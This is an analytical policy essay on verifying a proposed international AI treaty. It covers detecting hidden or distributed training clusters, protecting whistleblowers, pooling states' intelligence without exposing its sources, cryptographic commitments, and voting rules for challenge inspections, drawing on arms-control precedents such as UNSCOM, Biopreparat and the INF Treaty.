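During training, chips exchange huge amounts of data, but most of it stays inside the building. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that traffic with the outside world is modest and irregular, and that a careful operator could eliminate it by disconnecting the training network. They don't estimate the project size at which signals intelligence would fail. A badly protected large project might be easier to discover than a small one whose staff never discuss it by phone.

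Intelligence agencies may learn more from the people around a project than from its chips. An agency that reads officials' budget approvals, engineers' complaints about delays and suppliers' invoices may learn what a site is for. People on lawful projects send similar messages, so a short extract can mislead. Only a few governments can collect such material at scale, and an inspectorate would depend on what they chose to share.

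### When the work is in several places

Developers can also spread one training run over several smaller sites, which makes it harder to detect, as Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, explain. How much harder depends on how well governments can spot the smaller sites. Suppose they have a 95% chance of finding one large site. If the same chips are in ten places, and governments have an independent 10% chance of finding each, their chance of finding at least one is:

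1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%

If the chance for each site is only 2%, the combined chance falls to 18%. An unsuccessful search would then be very weak evidence that no hidden run had taken place.

Finding one of the ten clusters would show that the state had an undeclared cluster, if it was above the treaty's limit. Investigators would still have to find the others, or someone who knew about them, to work out the size of the run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* identifies chip custody records and whistleblowers as two methods that could still work when a developer uses small clusters. Splitting the work may even make whistleblowing more likely, since more buildings usually need more staff, and one person who knows the whole plan could reveal every site.

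### Insiders

Insiders matter most at small and military sites, where the other signs are weakest. A container holding a hundred chips looks like any other container from above. A guarded building with its own generators is normal on a military base, and the MIRI draft would give foreign inspectors less physical access to sensitive sites than to commercial ones. But someone still has to install the chips and run the software. A technician may be able to report how many chips there are, and an engineer may be able to report what they are computing, neither of which satellite images can show.

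Two Soviet scientists showed how much an insider can add to outside evidence. The Soviet Union ran much of its secret biological weapons programme through a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Western governments had suspicions. In 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, near a military laboratory, but the Soviet government blamed infected meat, and some American scientists believed it. Satellites could photograph the laboratories, but a plant that makes vaccines looks much like one that makes weapons.

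In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain during a business trip to Paris. He told British intelligence that the organisation was developing plague and other diseases as weapons. The British and American governments confronted Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, and in January 1991 their experts visited four Biopreparat sites. Their hosts had prepared carefully and admitted nothing. One of the officials managing the visit was Kanatjan Alibekov, Biopreparat's deputy head, later known as Ken Alibek.

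That December, Alibek joined a Soviet delegation to American laboratories, where he expected to find a rival programme. He saw only abandoned or peaceful sites and concluded that his government had misled him. He left Biopreparat and moved to the United States in 1992, the year President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed. Because Alibek had helped run the whole organisation, he could describe work at dozens of sites, whereas Pasechnik knew his own institute best.

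The defectors' evidence was decisive, but it came late. The Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people and violated the Biological Weapons Convention for fourteen years before the first senior scientist defected. A forbidden training run might need a few dozen people and last a month. Some of them might report it because they feared the model could kill them too, a motive few Soviet scientists had. Scher and colleagues rely partly on this motive. But people who fear superintelligence are unlikely to volunteer for a secret project to build it, and a government would presumably try not to recruit them.

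### What Article X would promise

Article X of the MIRI draft is meant to make informing less dangerous. It covers employees, contractors, officials, suppliers and researchers who give credible information in good faith about a violation, as well as relatives and close associates who help them or are at risk because of them. The article is nearly the same in the paper and in the web text from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

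The inspectorate would run secure reporting channels that people could use anonymously, and each state would set up its own channel connected to the inspectorate's. Workers on a secret government project would have little reason to trust their state's channel, so the international one would have to withstand surveillance by that state. Scher and Thiergart add that inspectors should be able to interview AI workers in neutral places, with guarantees of their safety.

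States would have to prevent retaliation, including dismissal, blacklisting, threats, criminal charges and imprisonment. Contracts that forbid staff to talk could not be enforced against protected reports. AI companies have used such contracts. Until a public outcry in 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. Mistreating a whistleblower would itself breach the treaty. If a state imprisoned an engineer for reporting a hidden cluster, other governments might be able to prove the imprisonment even if they never found the chips.

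Article X also requires states to offer whistleblowers and their families asylum or humanitarian protection, issue them travel documents and arrange safe transit. Scher and colleagues suggest the 1951 Refugee Convention as a framework, though they think it may need an amendment to cover people who report AI violations. That convention defines a refugee as someone already outside their own country. Pasechnik could defect because the Soviet Union let him travel to Paris, but a state with a secret AI project could take away its engineers' passports.

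Leaving the country does not always protect an informant from its government. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Israel's Dimona nuclear site, gave photographs of the site to a British newspaper. Israeli agents lured him from London to Rome, abducted him and took him back to Israel, where he spent 18 years in prison. Israel has never joined the NPT, but joining would not have protected him. Scher and colleagues note that neither the treaty nor the IAEA's safeguards protect informants from their own governments.

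### Paying people to inform

Scher and colleagues consider going further and letting states pay whistleblowers, but warn that people may see this as "paying citizens to defect on their own countries". They don't answer this objection. A government could reasonably worry that a foreign intelligence service would use the rewards to recruit its engineers and then ask them about other military secrets.

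One reply is that the informant is helping to enforce a promise the state has made. Every party would accept the same rule, and the protection would cover only information about violations. Governments also reward defectors without any treaty, so leaving rewards out of an AI treaty would not stop their competition for defectors. A 1949 law lets the CIA bring up to 100 people a year into the United States, along with their immediate families, and a 1992 law offered 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union and the Baltic states.

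The reply is a stronger defense of asylum than of cash rewards. Asylum makes it safer to tell the truth, and it is worth less to someone who has nothing to report. A large cash reward may persuade a frightened technician to speak, but it also gives other people a reason to invent stories that investigators would have to check. American financial regulators accept that risk. They pay informants 10% to 30% of the penalties collected in large cases, but only after the information has led to a successful case. An AI treaty could likewise require inspectors to confirm a report before any reward is paid.

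### What the law protects today

In the European Union, the AI Act extends the general whistleblower law to people who report breaches of the Act, as Scher and colleagues note. That law, passed in 2019, covers employees, contractors and suppliers' staff. A company that dismisses someone who made a report has to prove that it had another reason. The European Commission's AI Office opened a confidential reporting channel in November 2025. But the whistleblower law leaves national rules on classified information in place and the AI Act has a military exemption, so neither would give much protection to a worker at a secret military site.

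Whistleblower protection is patchier in the United States. California's SB 53 forbids developers of the largest models to punish employees who warn the state's attorney general, federal authorities or their own managers about a catastrophic risk, but it covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. An engineer who installed chips in an unlisted building would probably fall outside it. The state's general labour law protects employees who report a suspected crime or breach of regulations to a public authority, but no American law yet bans a large training run. In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal bill to protect AI whistleblowers, but Congress had not passed it by the end of that year.

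None of these laws gives workers a right to report to a foreign inspectorate. An American who told such an inspectorate about a classified cluster could go to prison under the Espionage Act, and China widened its counter-espionage law in 2023 to cover any documents or data related to national security. To make Article X work at military sites, both countries would have to change their criminal law as well as their employment law.

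## How could rival states pool intelligence without exposing its sources?

A government might learn about a hidden cluster from an engineer at the site or from an intercepted phone call. It then has to persuade other governments before anyone will investigate, and showing them the evidence is the most persuasive way to do so. But the evidence often reveals its source. The suspected state can then arrest the engineer or stop using the phones, and the next hidden cluster will be harder to find.

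President Reagan risked exposing an intelligence source in April 1986, when he ordered air strikes on Libya in response to the bombing of a West Berlin nightclub. To show that Libya was responsible, he described on television the messages that Tripoli and its embassy in East Berlin had exchanged, and gave their dates. Libya could conclude from this that the Americans were reading the embassy's messages, and it reportedly changed its codes soon afterwards.

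### What a secretive inspectorate can offer

*The Disclosure Dilemma* (Carnegie and Carson, 2019) argues that international organisations can be just as useful for keeping information secret as for making it public, which is what political scientists usually value them for. A state that doesn't want to publish its evidence can give it to a treaty's staff in confidence. The staff can compare it with their own records, decide whether it is credible, and ask the suspected state about a site without explaining why.

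Carnegie and Carson collected data on intelligence disclosures and examined every known case of nuclear proliferation. They found that states shared more intelligence once the IAEA had become better at protecting secrets, and that the number of undeclared nuclear facilities fell. It is hard to tell how much of the fall was due to better secrecy, because the IAEA only began to seek intelligence systematically after 1991, when the Cold War was ending and inspectors were also gaining new powers. The count also excludes any facilities that remain undiscovered.

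Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, also favours sharing intelligence with inspectors. National intelligence agencies are better at finding the first evidence of secret work, while inspectors have the legitimacy to visit the site and confirm or disprove it. Arms control agreements generally permit such sharing, but it remains controversial.

The IAEA's experience may not apply to rival states that both distrust the inspecting body. The United States and its allies supplied much of the Agency's intelligence, and suspects such as Iran and Syria had little influence over its staff. Under an AI treaty, the United States and China would probably have the most intelligence to share, and they would also be the most likely suspects. Besides preventing public leaks, the inspectorate would have to keep American evidence from China and Chinese evidence from the United States,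 while probably employing citizens of both.

Even the IAEA has faced demands from its own members, including Russia, to explain how it would use intelligence from other governments. The demands came after specialists had spent a decade changing the safeguards system without explaining the changes to member states, according to *Intel Inside* (Hibbs 2012). The members had some reason to worry, since a state that decides what inspectors hear, and when, partly decides whom they investigate. Carnegie and Carson acknowledge that confidential sharing gives suppliers this kind of leverage.

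States may also keep quiet for reasons other than protecting sources. Carnegie and Carson argue in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* that publicising violations can weaken a treaty, because the other members learn that cheating is more common than they thought and feel more threatened by the violator. A government that read about a rival's secret training run might start one of its own. A state that wants the treaty to survive may therefore prefer to confront the violator in private.

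### The rules of exchange

Intelligence services already share secrets under rules that an inspectorate could borrow. Suppose a government intercepts a call in which an engineer complains about the cooling in a building full of AI chips, and tells an ally. Under **originator control**, also called the third party rule, the ally may not pass this on without the first government's consent. Scher and colleagues note that the rule can keep shared information even from oversight bodies. A "need to know" rule limits who in the ally's government may read the report, so it might reach only the analysts studying that site.

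The first government can also remove the source from the report it shares. Its own file would contain the engineer's name and the time of the call, but the version for its ally might say only that a building at a certain address probably holds more than 1,000 AI chips.

A reader of an anonymous summary can't judge how good the source is, or tell whether two reports come from the same person. Suppose inspectors think there is a 5% chance that a building hides a cluster, and an informant is four times as likely to report a cluster if there is one than if there isn't. One such report raises the chance to about 17%, and two independent reports raise it to about 46%. If the same informant talked to two governments and both sent in anonymous summaries, the inspectors would count them as independent reports and put the chance at 46% instead of 17%.

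Before the Iraq War, American agencies got their first reports that Iraq was buying uranium from Niger from another government's summaries. The IAEA received copies of the underlying papers in February 2003 and told the Security Council on 7 March that they were not authentic. One letter bore the name of a foreign minister who had left office more than ten years earlier. The inspectors could see this only because they had the letter itself rather than a summary.

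States can compromise by showing material without handing it over, as the United States did with its satellite images of Yongbyon. This lets other governments examine the evidence, but the accused state may still be unable to answer it. In 2008 the IAEA reported that it had received much of the material on Iran's alleged warhead work only in electronic form and was not authorised to give Iran copies. Iran called the documents forgeries and complained that it could not respond to papers it was not allowed to have. Secret evidence is therefore more useful for deciding where inspectors should look than for proving a violation.

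### The UN Special Commission in Iraq

UNSCOM, the commission that the Security Council created in 1991 to disarm Iraq, depended on intelligence from others. More than 40 countries assisted it, according to RFE/RL's *Iraq* (1999). The United States lent it a U-2 spy plane, and a task force staffed largely by the CIA routinely exchanged information with it about suspected sites until 1998, according to *The Lead-up to Renewed Inspections*, part of a US congressional report.

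Foreign governments also knew what their companies had sold to Iraq. Most were at first reluctant to share this, since it could embarrass them, but the Washington Institute credits UNSCOM's record of confidentiality with changing their minds. The inspectors used such information to compare what Iraq had bought with what it could show it had used or destroyed. They learned, for example, that Iraq had imported about 40 tons of growth medium for bacteria, far more than its hospitals needed. In July 1995 Iraq admitted making biological weapons agents. Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamil defected the next month, and Iraq then surrendered many more documents.

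This is the best case for pooling intelligence, because no single country's sales records would have revealed the scale of the programme. An AI inspectorate could combine chip sellers' records in the same way.

UNSCOM also became a cover for American espionage. From March 1996, it sent video from cameras at Iraqi weapons sites to Baghdad through a chain of radio relays. Gellman (1999) reported in the Washington Post that the American technicians who built and maintained the relays were intelligence operatives who had hidden antennas in them to intercept the Iraqi army's ordinary communications. UNSCOM had not agreed to this and did not benefit from it. American officials told Gellman that they had considered the danger of discrediting arms control, but thought the stakes were high and discovery unlikely.

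Gellman relied on unnamed officials and on documents. Rolf Ekéus, who had led UNSCOM until 1997, doubted the story because Iraqi technicians regularly took the relay stations apart and should have noticed anything odd. But the CIA, the Pentagon and the White House declined to repeat their earlier denials.

The US government did confirm a separate operation, which UNSCOM's leaders had requested. The United States had intercepted the radio messages of the Iraqi security services that protected Saddam Hussein and were hiding weapons from inspectors. Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* reports that the United States gave UNSCOM the parts relevant to disarmament and kept the rest. According to the first press reports, the information helped the United States choose targets for its air strikes in December 1998.

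Iraq had already banned inspections in August 1998, and the inspectors had left just before the strikes, but the scandal made their return much less likely. Two days after the first reports in January 1999, Crossette (1999) wrote in *Reports of U.S. Spying Dim Outlook for Iraq Inspections* that diplomats doubted the inspection system would survive. UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, announced in February that he would not seek another term. The Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a new commission that December, and inspectors did not return to Iraq until November 2002.

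To avoid a repeat, a UN panel under the Brazilian ambassador Celso Amorim had recommended that the relationship with intelligence providers be "one-way only", as quoted by the Acronym Institute. That meant states could give the inspectors information but should expect nothing in return. The panel also wanted inspectors to be UN employees instead of experts on loan from governments, according to Arms Control Today's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*.

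The Institute for Science and International Security thought the one-way rule went too far. If inspectors visit a site and find nothing, the state whose tip sent them there needs to know, so it can stop trusting the informant. States are also more willing to keep supplying information if they see inspectors using it. The institute wanted a controlled exchange, limited to questions within the inspectors' mandate.

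Feedback on a specific tip seems worth allowing, and banning it would not have stopped the hidden antennas. The rule on staff would have helped more, because the operation depended on technicians the US government had lent to UNSCOM. An AI inspectorate would face the same temptation, because it would install monitoring equipment inside foreign data centres, where a hidden device might collect company secrets and military plans. Host states would want their own engineers to examine every piece of equipment first, but if Gellman's account is right, Iraqi engineers had that chance and missed the antennas.

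### The monitoring team on North Korea

When an international body stops working, a group of like-minded states can pool intelligence without it. For 15 years a UN panel of experts monitored sanctions on North Korea and reported to the Security Council. In March 2024 Russia, which was receiving North Korean weapons, vetoed the panel's renewal, and China abstained.

In October 2024, eleven states created the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT): the United States, South Korea, Japan, Australia, New Zealand, Canada, Britain, France, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands. The team's first report, in May 2025, covered military cooperation between North Korea and Russia. A report in October 2025 described North Korea's hacking and its use of remote IT workers to earn money abroad.

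MSMT's *The DPRK’s Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (September 2026) estimates that between 35,600 and 101,280 North Koreans work in at least 17 countries, although the Security Council ordered all North Korean workers abroad to return home by 2019. Nearly all are in China and Russia, and they earned the North Korean government between $450 million and $800 million in 2025.

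The team combines its members' intelligence with public information. It says it cannot independently verify all the media reports it uses, but has "high confidence" in its claims. Before publishing the report, it warned 35 countries so that they could investigate or reply, and it included replies that offered new facts. The parties to an AI treaty could easily do the same. This would give an honest government a chance to correct a mistake before the accusation becomes public, though it would also give a guilty government time to move its chips.

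Readers can't inspect the members' intelligence, so they still have to take much of the report on trust. The highest estimate of the number of workers is almost three times the lowest. That uncertainty is easy to leave out. *N. Korea denounces sanctions report as 'illegal,' calls overseas labor 'legitimate'* (The Korea Times, 2026), for example, gives the figure as "around 100,000".

North Korea rejects both the team and its findings. Hou (2026), in *North Korea denounces MSMT as ‘ghost group’ over its overseas labor findings*, reports that North Korea has called the team a "ghost group" backed by the United States. TRT World's *N Korea slams monitoring group's report on its military cooperation with Russia* quotes North Korea calling the team a "political tool" of the West. North Korea also argues that no third party may investigate its relations with other countries.

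The complaint about neutrality is partly justified, even though it comes from the state under sanctions. All eleven members are American allies or close partners, and the team examines their adversaries. A similar coalition for AI would probably not publish evidence of a secret American cluster. The old panel had Russian and Chinese experts, so its findings were harder to dismiss. But a mixed panel can also protect its members' governments. In 2018 the United States accused Russia of pressing the panel to remove evidence of Russian violations from a report.

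The team's members don't regard it as a full replacement for the panel. Their joint statement, in Tulsa Today's *North Korea Slave Labor Trade* (2026), urges the Security Council to restore the panel. The team's reports help governments that already want to act. In late October its members and the European Union welcomed new American, Australian and EU sanctions over cyber activities and overseas workers, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026). But the reports can't make China or Russia send North Korean workers home, and about 10,000 new workers arrived in China between January 2025 and January 2026.

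### The information unit in the MIRI draft

Both versions of the MIRI draft put an Information Consolidation division inside the inspectorate to receive states' intelligence. No state would have to spy for it or hand anything over. Scher and colleagues think this voluntary arrangement is enough, because any government that fears superintelligence will watch its rivals anyway. But a state might watch closely and still share very little, so the division would have to earn states' trust.

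The division would have to protect commercial, industrial and state secrets. It would also have to protect the identities of people who use the draft's reporting channels, and disclose them only when strictly necessary. Scher and colleagues say the division must be secure enough to convince intelligence services that sharing puts their methods at minimal risk. They suggest that another division of the inspectorate, which would verify the limits on research, might borrow originator control.

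The November 2025 paper adds a rule that works against protecting sources. Under paragraph 4(b) of Article X, the inspectorate would give the United States and China "all information it receives or generates", including declarations, monitoring data and inspection results, and could not filter or withhold any of it. The September web text, *Article X* from If Anyone Builds It, does not contain this rule.

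The rule makes sense for declarations and inspection results. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China to insist on reaching their own conclusions, and both need the same data to do so. The rule also prevents the staff from secretly favouring either country.

If the United States told the inspectorate that it had intercepted calls about a hidden Chinese cluster, the inspectorate would have to tell China. It would also have to give Washington any Chinese evidence about an American cluster. Each state would therefore probably hold back its best evidence against the other, which is the evidence the treaty most needs.

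Third states would have similar reasons to hold back. South Korea might detect something in China that American satellites had missed, but reporting it would show China what South Korea could see. Even a report about a cluster in another country would show both powers how good South Korea's intelligence was. South Korea would probably tell only the United States, under originator control, and not the inspectorate.

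The rule would be most dangerous for insiders. Suppose a Chinese engineer reports a secret site where 60 people work. The report gives the number of chips that arrived on a certain day. Only twelve of the 60 knew that number, and only three of those twelve were there that day. Even if the inspectorate removed the engineer's name, Chinese investigators would have just three people to question. An American engineer who reported a secret American site would run the same risk. The draft doesn't specify whether the duty to protect informants overrides the duty to withhold nothing, so an engineer would be wise to assume that it doesn't.

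The web text is safer for states that supply intelligence, but it doesn't fully protect them. If Anyone Builds It's *Article III* gives the five permanent members of the UN Security Council seats on a council of 15. That council would consider "the information at hand" before approving a challenge inspection, so the suspect or its allies might see the evidence.

A better rule would have the inspectorate send declarations, monitoring data and inspection results to the United States and China automatically, but pass on intelligence only with the supplier's consent. Informants' reports could stay with a few staff, who would give everyone else only the address and the suspected breach. Both powers might dislike an inspectorate that holds accusations they cannot read, but without such a rule few people would report either of them to it.

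### Three ways to share

States could send intelligence to a central unit (as in the MIRI draft), exchange it directly with the rival concerned, or pool it within a coalition.

| Design | Closest precedent | Who sees the evidence | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central unit | The IAEA; UNSCOM | The treaty's staff, and whoever they must inform | It can combine reports from states that don't trust one another | One leak or spying scandal can discredit it |
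| Bilateral exchange | The US–Soviet consultative commission | The two rivals | It is private, and either side can back down quietly | Nobody else can judge a denial |
| Coalition of the willing | The North Korea monitoring team | The members, then the public in part | No outsider can veto it | The accused can call it partisan |

From 1973, the United States and the Soviet Union privately discussed suspected breaches of their first nuclear arms treaties in a bilateral body, the Standing Consultative Commission. The Americans asked about a Soviet air-defence radar that seemed to be tracking missiles, a use that the 1972 treaty on missile defences restricted, and the activity soon stopped. The Soviets asked about shelters that the Americans had put over missile silos, and the Americans eventually changed them.

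These questions gave away little, since each side knew that the other had satellites. A question about a particular warehouse could expose the source if only an insider knew what it held. The commission also failed when the breach was deliberate. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk that the treaty did not allow. The Soviet Union insisted that the radar was for tracking objects in space and did not admit the violation until 1989.

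Bilateral exchange is probably the best first step when the United States and China have doubts about each other, because it can clear up a misunderstanding before either government takes a public position. But it excludes smaller states, and it can't resolve the dispute if the accused state denies the violation. A coalition can keep gathering evidence when the treaty's bodies are blocked, but if every member is an ally of the accuser, its report will persuade few other states. A central unit could persuade more states, because its staff could check one side's evidence against declarations and inspections. A treaty could use all three, as long as evidence given to the central unit did not have to be shared with the suspected state.

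### Proving later what a state knew earlier

If a state reveals its secret evidence only after an inspection has found something, the suspect can claim that the state made up the evidence afterwards. A **cryptographic commitment** solves this problem. It works like a sealed envelope that the state hands out now and opens later, except that nobody can look inside early or swap the contents.

The tool is a hash function, a public procedure that turns a file of any length into a short string of digits. The same file always gives the same string, and changing one letter gives a completely different one. The state takes its file m, adds a long random number r, and publishes only the result:

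c = H(r ‖ m)

Here H is the hash function, and the bars mean that the state joins r and m into one file. The string c reveals nothing useful about the file. To open the envelope, the state publishes r and m. Anyone can then run them through H and check that the result is c.

The random number prevents guessing. Without it, if the file were just the address of one of 1,000 known buildings, the suspect could hash all 1,000 addresses and see which one matched. Adding 256 random binary digits creates far too many combinations to try.

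The state can't cheat by changing the file either, because it would need two files that give the same string. For SHA-256, a widely used hash function, finding such a pair should take about 2^128 attempts. At 10^21 attempts a second, roughly the rate of all the world's bitcoin miners in 2025, this would take about 11 billion years.

The state can also protect its source by committing to each page of the file separately. It can then later reveal the page with the address and the suspected number of chips while keeping the page that names the informant secret.

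A government could easily abuse the method by sealing accusations against 1,000 buildings and opening only the one that turned out to be right. The treaty could limit how many envelopes each state may submit, or require each state to open the address page of every envelope after a few years, including those about buildings where inspectors found nothing.

A commitment also can't start an investigation, because it hides the evidence that would persuade other states. It helps most when a state has to delay its accusation. The United States released photographs taken inside Syria's reactor seven months after the building was bombed in 2007, and Syria dismissed them as fakes. If the United States had published a commitment to the photographs before the bombing, it could have proved that they weren't produced afterwards to justify the attack, but not that they were genuine, because a state can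 also commit to forged photographs.

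## Who could open an investigation, who would carry it out and who could block it?

Suppose the United States suspects that a warehouse in western China hides 2,000 AI chips, and is willing to show other governments part of its evidence. Under the MIRI draft, it could ask China about the building, request an inspection and, if inspectors found the chips, seek a ruling that China had broken the treaty. How far it got would depend largely on who votes, which differs greatly between the two versions of the draft.

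### From a question to a mandate

Under Article XI, the United States would first send China a clarification request, with copies to the head of the inspectorate and the executive council. China would have five days to answer, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. If Anyone Builds It's *Article XI Dispute Resolution* justifies the shorter deadline by the speed of digital developments. Because the council gets a copy of any formal request, a government that wants to give the other side a chance to resolve the matter privately would have to ask before it invokes the treaty.

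If China's answer is unconvincing, the United States can turn to the council, which could share what it knows, have the inspectorate compile documents, hold closed technical sessions and recommend a settlement. The United States could also request a challenge inspection. The draft doesn't say clearly whether a state must seek clarification before requesting one, so the treaty's members could end up arguing over this, as members of the chemical treaty have.

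The inspectorate's Information Consolidation division can present its own analysis to the council, which may then propose an inspection without a request from any government. If South Korea had a tip about China, it could pass it on and let the staff present the case, making it harder for China to single out an accuser. This would work better under the web text than under the paper's version, in which the inspectorate would show China the tip.

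Once the council approves an inspection, the inspectors need a mandate, meaning written orders on where they may go and what they must find out. The MIRI draft has no rules for mandates. Under the chemical treaty, the Director-General writes the mandate, which puts the accuser's request into practical instructions and must conform to that request. For the warehouse, an order to count the chips would be enough to prove that China had an undeclared site, but it would not entitle inspectors to ask what the chips had computed. An order to look for any breach of the treaty would cover both questions, but China could reasonably call it a licence to spy. As a compromise, the mandate could name a single suspected breach and let inspectors ask for a wider mandate if they see signs of another breach.

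### Four ways to decide

Council members will often disagree or prefer not to take sides, so it is useful to compare voting rules by whom they favour when the council is divided. The chemical treaty's rule favours the accuser because an inspection goes ahead unless a large majority stops it, whereas a rule that requires a majority in favour helps the suspect.

A consensus rule lets any one member block an inspection. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* notes that early international organisations decided unanimously because people believed nobody could impose a decision on a state against its will. The fourth option is to inspect without a vote whenever a measurement exceeds a set level.

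The table shows how these rules would work in the 15-seat council in the web text if all members attended and both the accuser and the suspect had seats.

| Rule | Closest example | What the suspect needs to stop an inspection | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes ahead unless three-quarters object | Chemical Weapons Convention | 12 of the 13 members that may vote | Hostile or frivolous requests |
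| Majority in favour | MIRI web text | Seven other members that oppose it or abstain | Members vote with their allies |
| Consensus | MIRI paper | Its own vote | Nobody can inspect a council member that objects |
| Automatic trigger | Proposal by Andersson Sundén and colleagues | No votes, but it could falsify the readings | False alarms |

### What China could block under each version

The council in the web text consists of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten members elected by the parties for two-year terms. The text does not stop a suspected country from voting on its own case. If China were the suspect and Russia sided with it, China could block an inspection if six of the twelve members besides China, Russia and the United States voted against it or abstained. China's trade probably gives it enough influence to get those six, but it would have to use that influence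 in each case.

The web text is also unclear about how to count a majority. Article X, on the If Anyone Builds It website, requires "a majority of the Executive Council", which suggests eight votes. Article III lets the council meet with ten members, and for some decisions counts only members who are present and voting. If that method applied to inspections, six votes could be enough. The difference could decide a close case. In 2011, for example, 17 members of the IAEA's Board voted against Syria, one short of a majority of the whole Board.

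Under the rules proposed in MIRI's *Summary* (2026), China alone could stop the inspection of the warehouse. The paper describes a council "initially and perhaps ultimately" made up of the United States and China, which decides by unanimous consensus. Other parties may request inspections, and the council may invite some of them to its discussions, but they have no vote. Even if inspectors found the chips, the council could not declare a violation unless China agreed.

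Scher and colleagues give several reasons for this arrangement. The United States and China lead the world in AI, so a treaty without either of them would fail, and both will have great influence over chips and research whatever the treaty says. Powerful states will join only if membership serves their interests. A small council can also revise the rules faster. The paper allows for other members but doesn't specify who they should be. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China to run their own verification programmes, so neither would rely on the council for all of its information.

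The objection is that the two states most able to train a dangerous model in secret could block any inspection of themselves. Fear of offending a great power may already deter states from requesting challenge inspections of countries it protects, and here the suspect could be the great power itself. Either state could also veto inspections of its allies.

The veto would matter less at declared sites. Every training run above 10^22 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site, so an American inspector might already be inside a Chinese data centre when a suspicion arose. But undeclared sites would have no resident inspectors, and a challenge inspection would be most useful there.

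Using the veto would be only partly an admission of guilt, because an innocent state might also want to keep foreigners out of a military building. This weakens one possible defense of the veto, that using it would give a violator away. Suppose the United States thinks there is a 30% chance that the warehouse holds a cluster. If China would certainly veto an inspection of a real cluster, and would veto half of all inspections of innocent but sensitive buildings, a veto would raise the chance to 46%, leaving the United States more worried but still unsure.

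It could then act alone, because Article XII allows a party with credible evidence to take "Protective Actions", up to and including military strikes, without asking the council first. The council would review a strike afterwards, but the United States could veto a finding against itself. These rules seem badly designed for a treaty meant to prevent a war over AI, because they make it easy to block an inspection and to use force.

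Great powers also probably don't always insist on a veto. The United States, Russia and China all joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which gives none of them a veto. This is weak evidence, since nobody has ever asked to inspect them under it. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 is a better precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union gave each other a fixed number of short-notice inspections under it, and each side used them without putting them to a vote.

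The drafters could get a similar result by excluding the suspect from the vote. The Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe used this "consensus minus one" rule to suspend Yugoslavia in 1992. In a council of two, the rule would leave the decision to the accuser, so the United States and China could each inspect the other at will until they reached the annual limit. If they find that unacceptable, a larger council would at least include other members they could try to persuade.

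### When a measurement decides

The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) analysed 31 arms control agreements and listed whether inspections are automatic or on request among the features that affect how well a treaty deters cheating. Andersson Sundén and colleagues favour automatic triggers because no one has to make an accusation.

How well a trigger works depends on where negotiators set it. Suppose an inspectorate monitors 500 declared sites and each week compares every site's electricity use with the work its operator reports. Its estimate of unexplained chip time is typically wrong by 2% of the site's capacity, and the errors follow a bell curve. If any gap above 6.2% triggers an inspection, an honest site will trigger one about once in 1,000 weeks, which means about 26 false alarms a year across all the sites. Raising the trigger to 7.4% cuts that to fewer than three.

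At a site with 10,000 H100s, a banned run of 10^24 FLOP completed in one week would use about 41% of the site's capacity for that week, so either trigger would detect it. A run at the post-training ceiling of 10^23 FLOP would use about 4%. The lower trigger would detect it about 15% of the time and the higher one about 5%. Automatic triggers are therefore promising for detecting large violations at declared sites but poor for detecting small ones.

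Triggers also depend on readings. A warehouse that China never declared would send none, so states would still need a way to request an inspection. Under the paper's proposal, the inspectorate would choose the trigger level, and China and the United States could each veto its choice. Agreeing on a level should still be easier than voting on a named suspect, because neither country would know in advance which site would set off the trigger.

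Random selection is another way to inspect an operator without implying suspicion. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that inspectors could visit only the largest clusters and check randomly chosen chips or racks to see whether anyone has tampered with the remote monitoring equipment. But this method, too, covers only sites that inspectors already know about.

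### Twenty inspections a year

Both versions of the MIRI draft allow at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any party's territory. The council could change the limit by a majority under the web text and by consensus under the paper. A limit protects states from harassment and makes it harder to use inspections for spying.

The INF Treaty also started with a limit of 20 short-notice inspections a year. That limit applied for three years, then fell to 15 a year for five years and ten a year for another five, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. It is not fully comparable with MIRI's limit, because each side could use its INF inspections freely. *A Status Report on INF Inspections* says a government could "check and recheck" any site listed in the treaty "for whatever reason". Under MIRI's proposal, the council must approve each inspection, and the inspections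 have to cover suspected sites anywhere in a country.

Twenty may be too few for that. If satellite images and electricity records left a shortlist of 50 buildings, one of which held a hidden cluster, inspectors who chose at random would have a 40% chance of finding it in the first year. If the state could move the chips to another building on the list after each visit, the chance would fall to:

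1 − (49/50)^20 ≈ 33%

The limit of 20 inspections makes good intelligence more valuable, because inspectors would do better with an informant's report or an intercepted message to guide them. Small countries would rarely need that many inspections, while the United States has so many data centres that a limit based on its computing power would make more sense.

The draft doesn't say how parties share the allowance. An ally of the suspect could use it up every January by requesting inspections of harmless buildings. The council could refuse those requests, but it might approve them if the suspect's allies held a majority. A separate allowance for each requesting state, or for each group of states, would prevent this.

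### Approving the inspectors

Both the inspected party and the party that requested the inspection must approve the team. Under the web text, the team's members would be officials of the inspectorate. The paper doesn't require this, so a team could include employees of national governments.

The approval rule gives a suspect some protection against another spying scandal like UNSCOM's, but it also lets the suspect stall by rejecting proposed inspectors until the chips are gone. The draft tries to prevent this by having the inspectorate keep lists of approved inspectors. The INF Treaty's inspection protocol, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, similarly required each side to hand over a list of proposed inspectors within a day of the treaty taking effect, before any dispute about a particular site.

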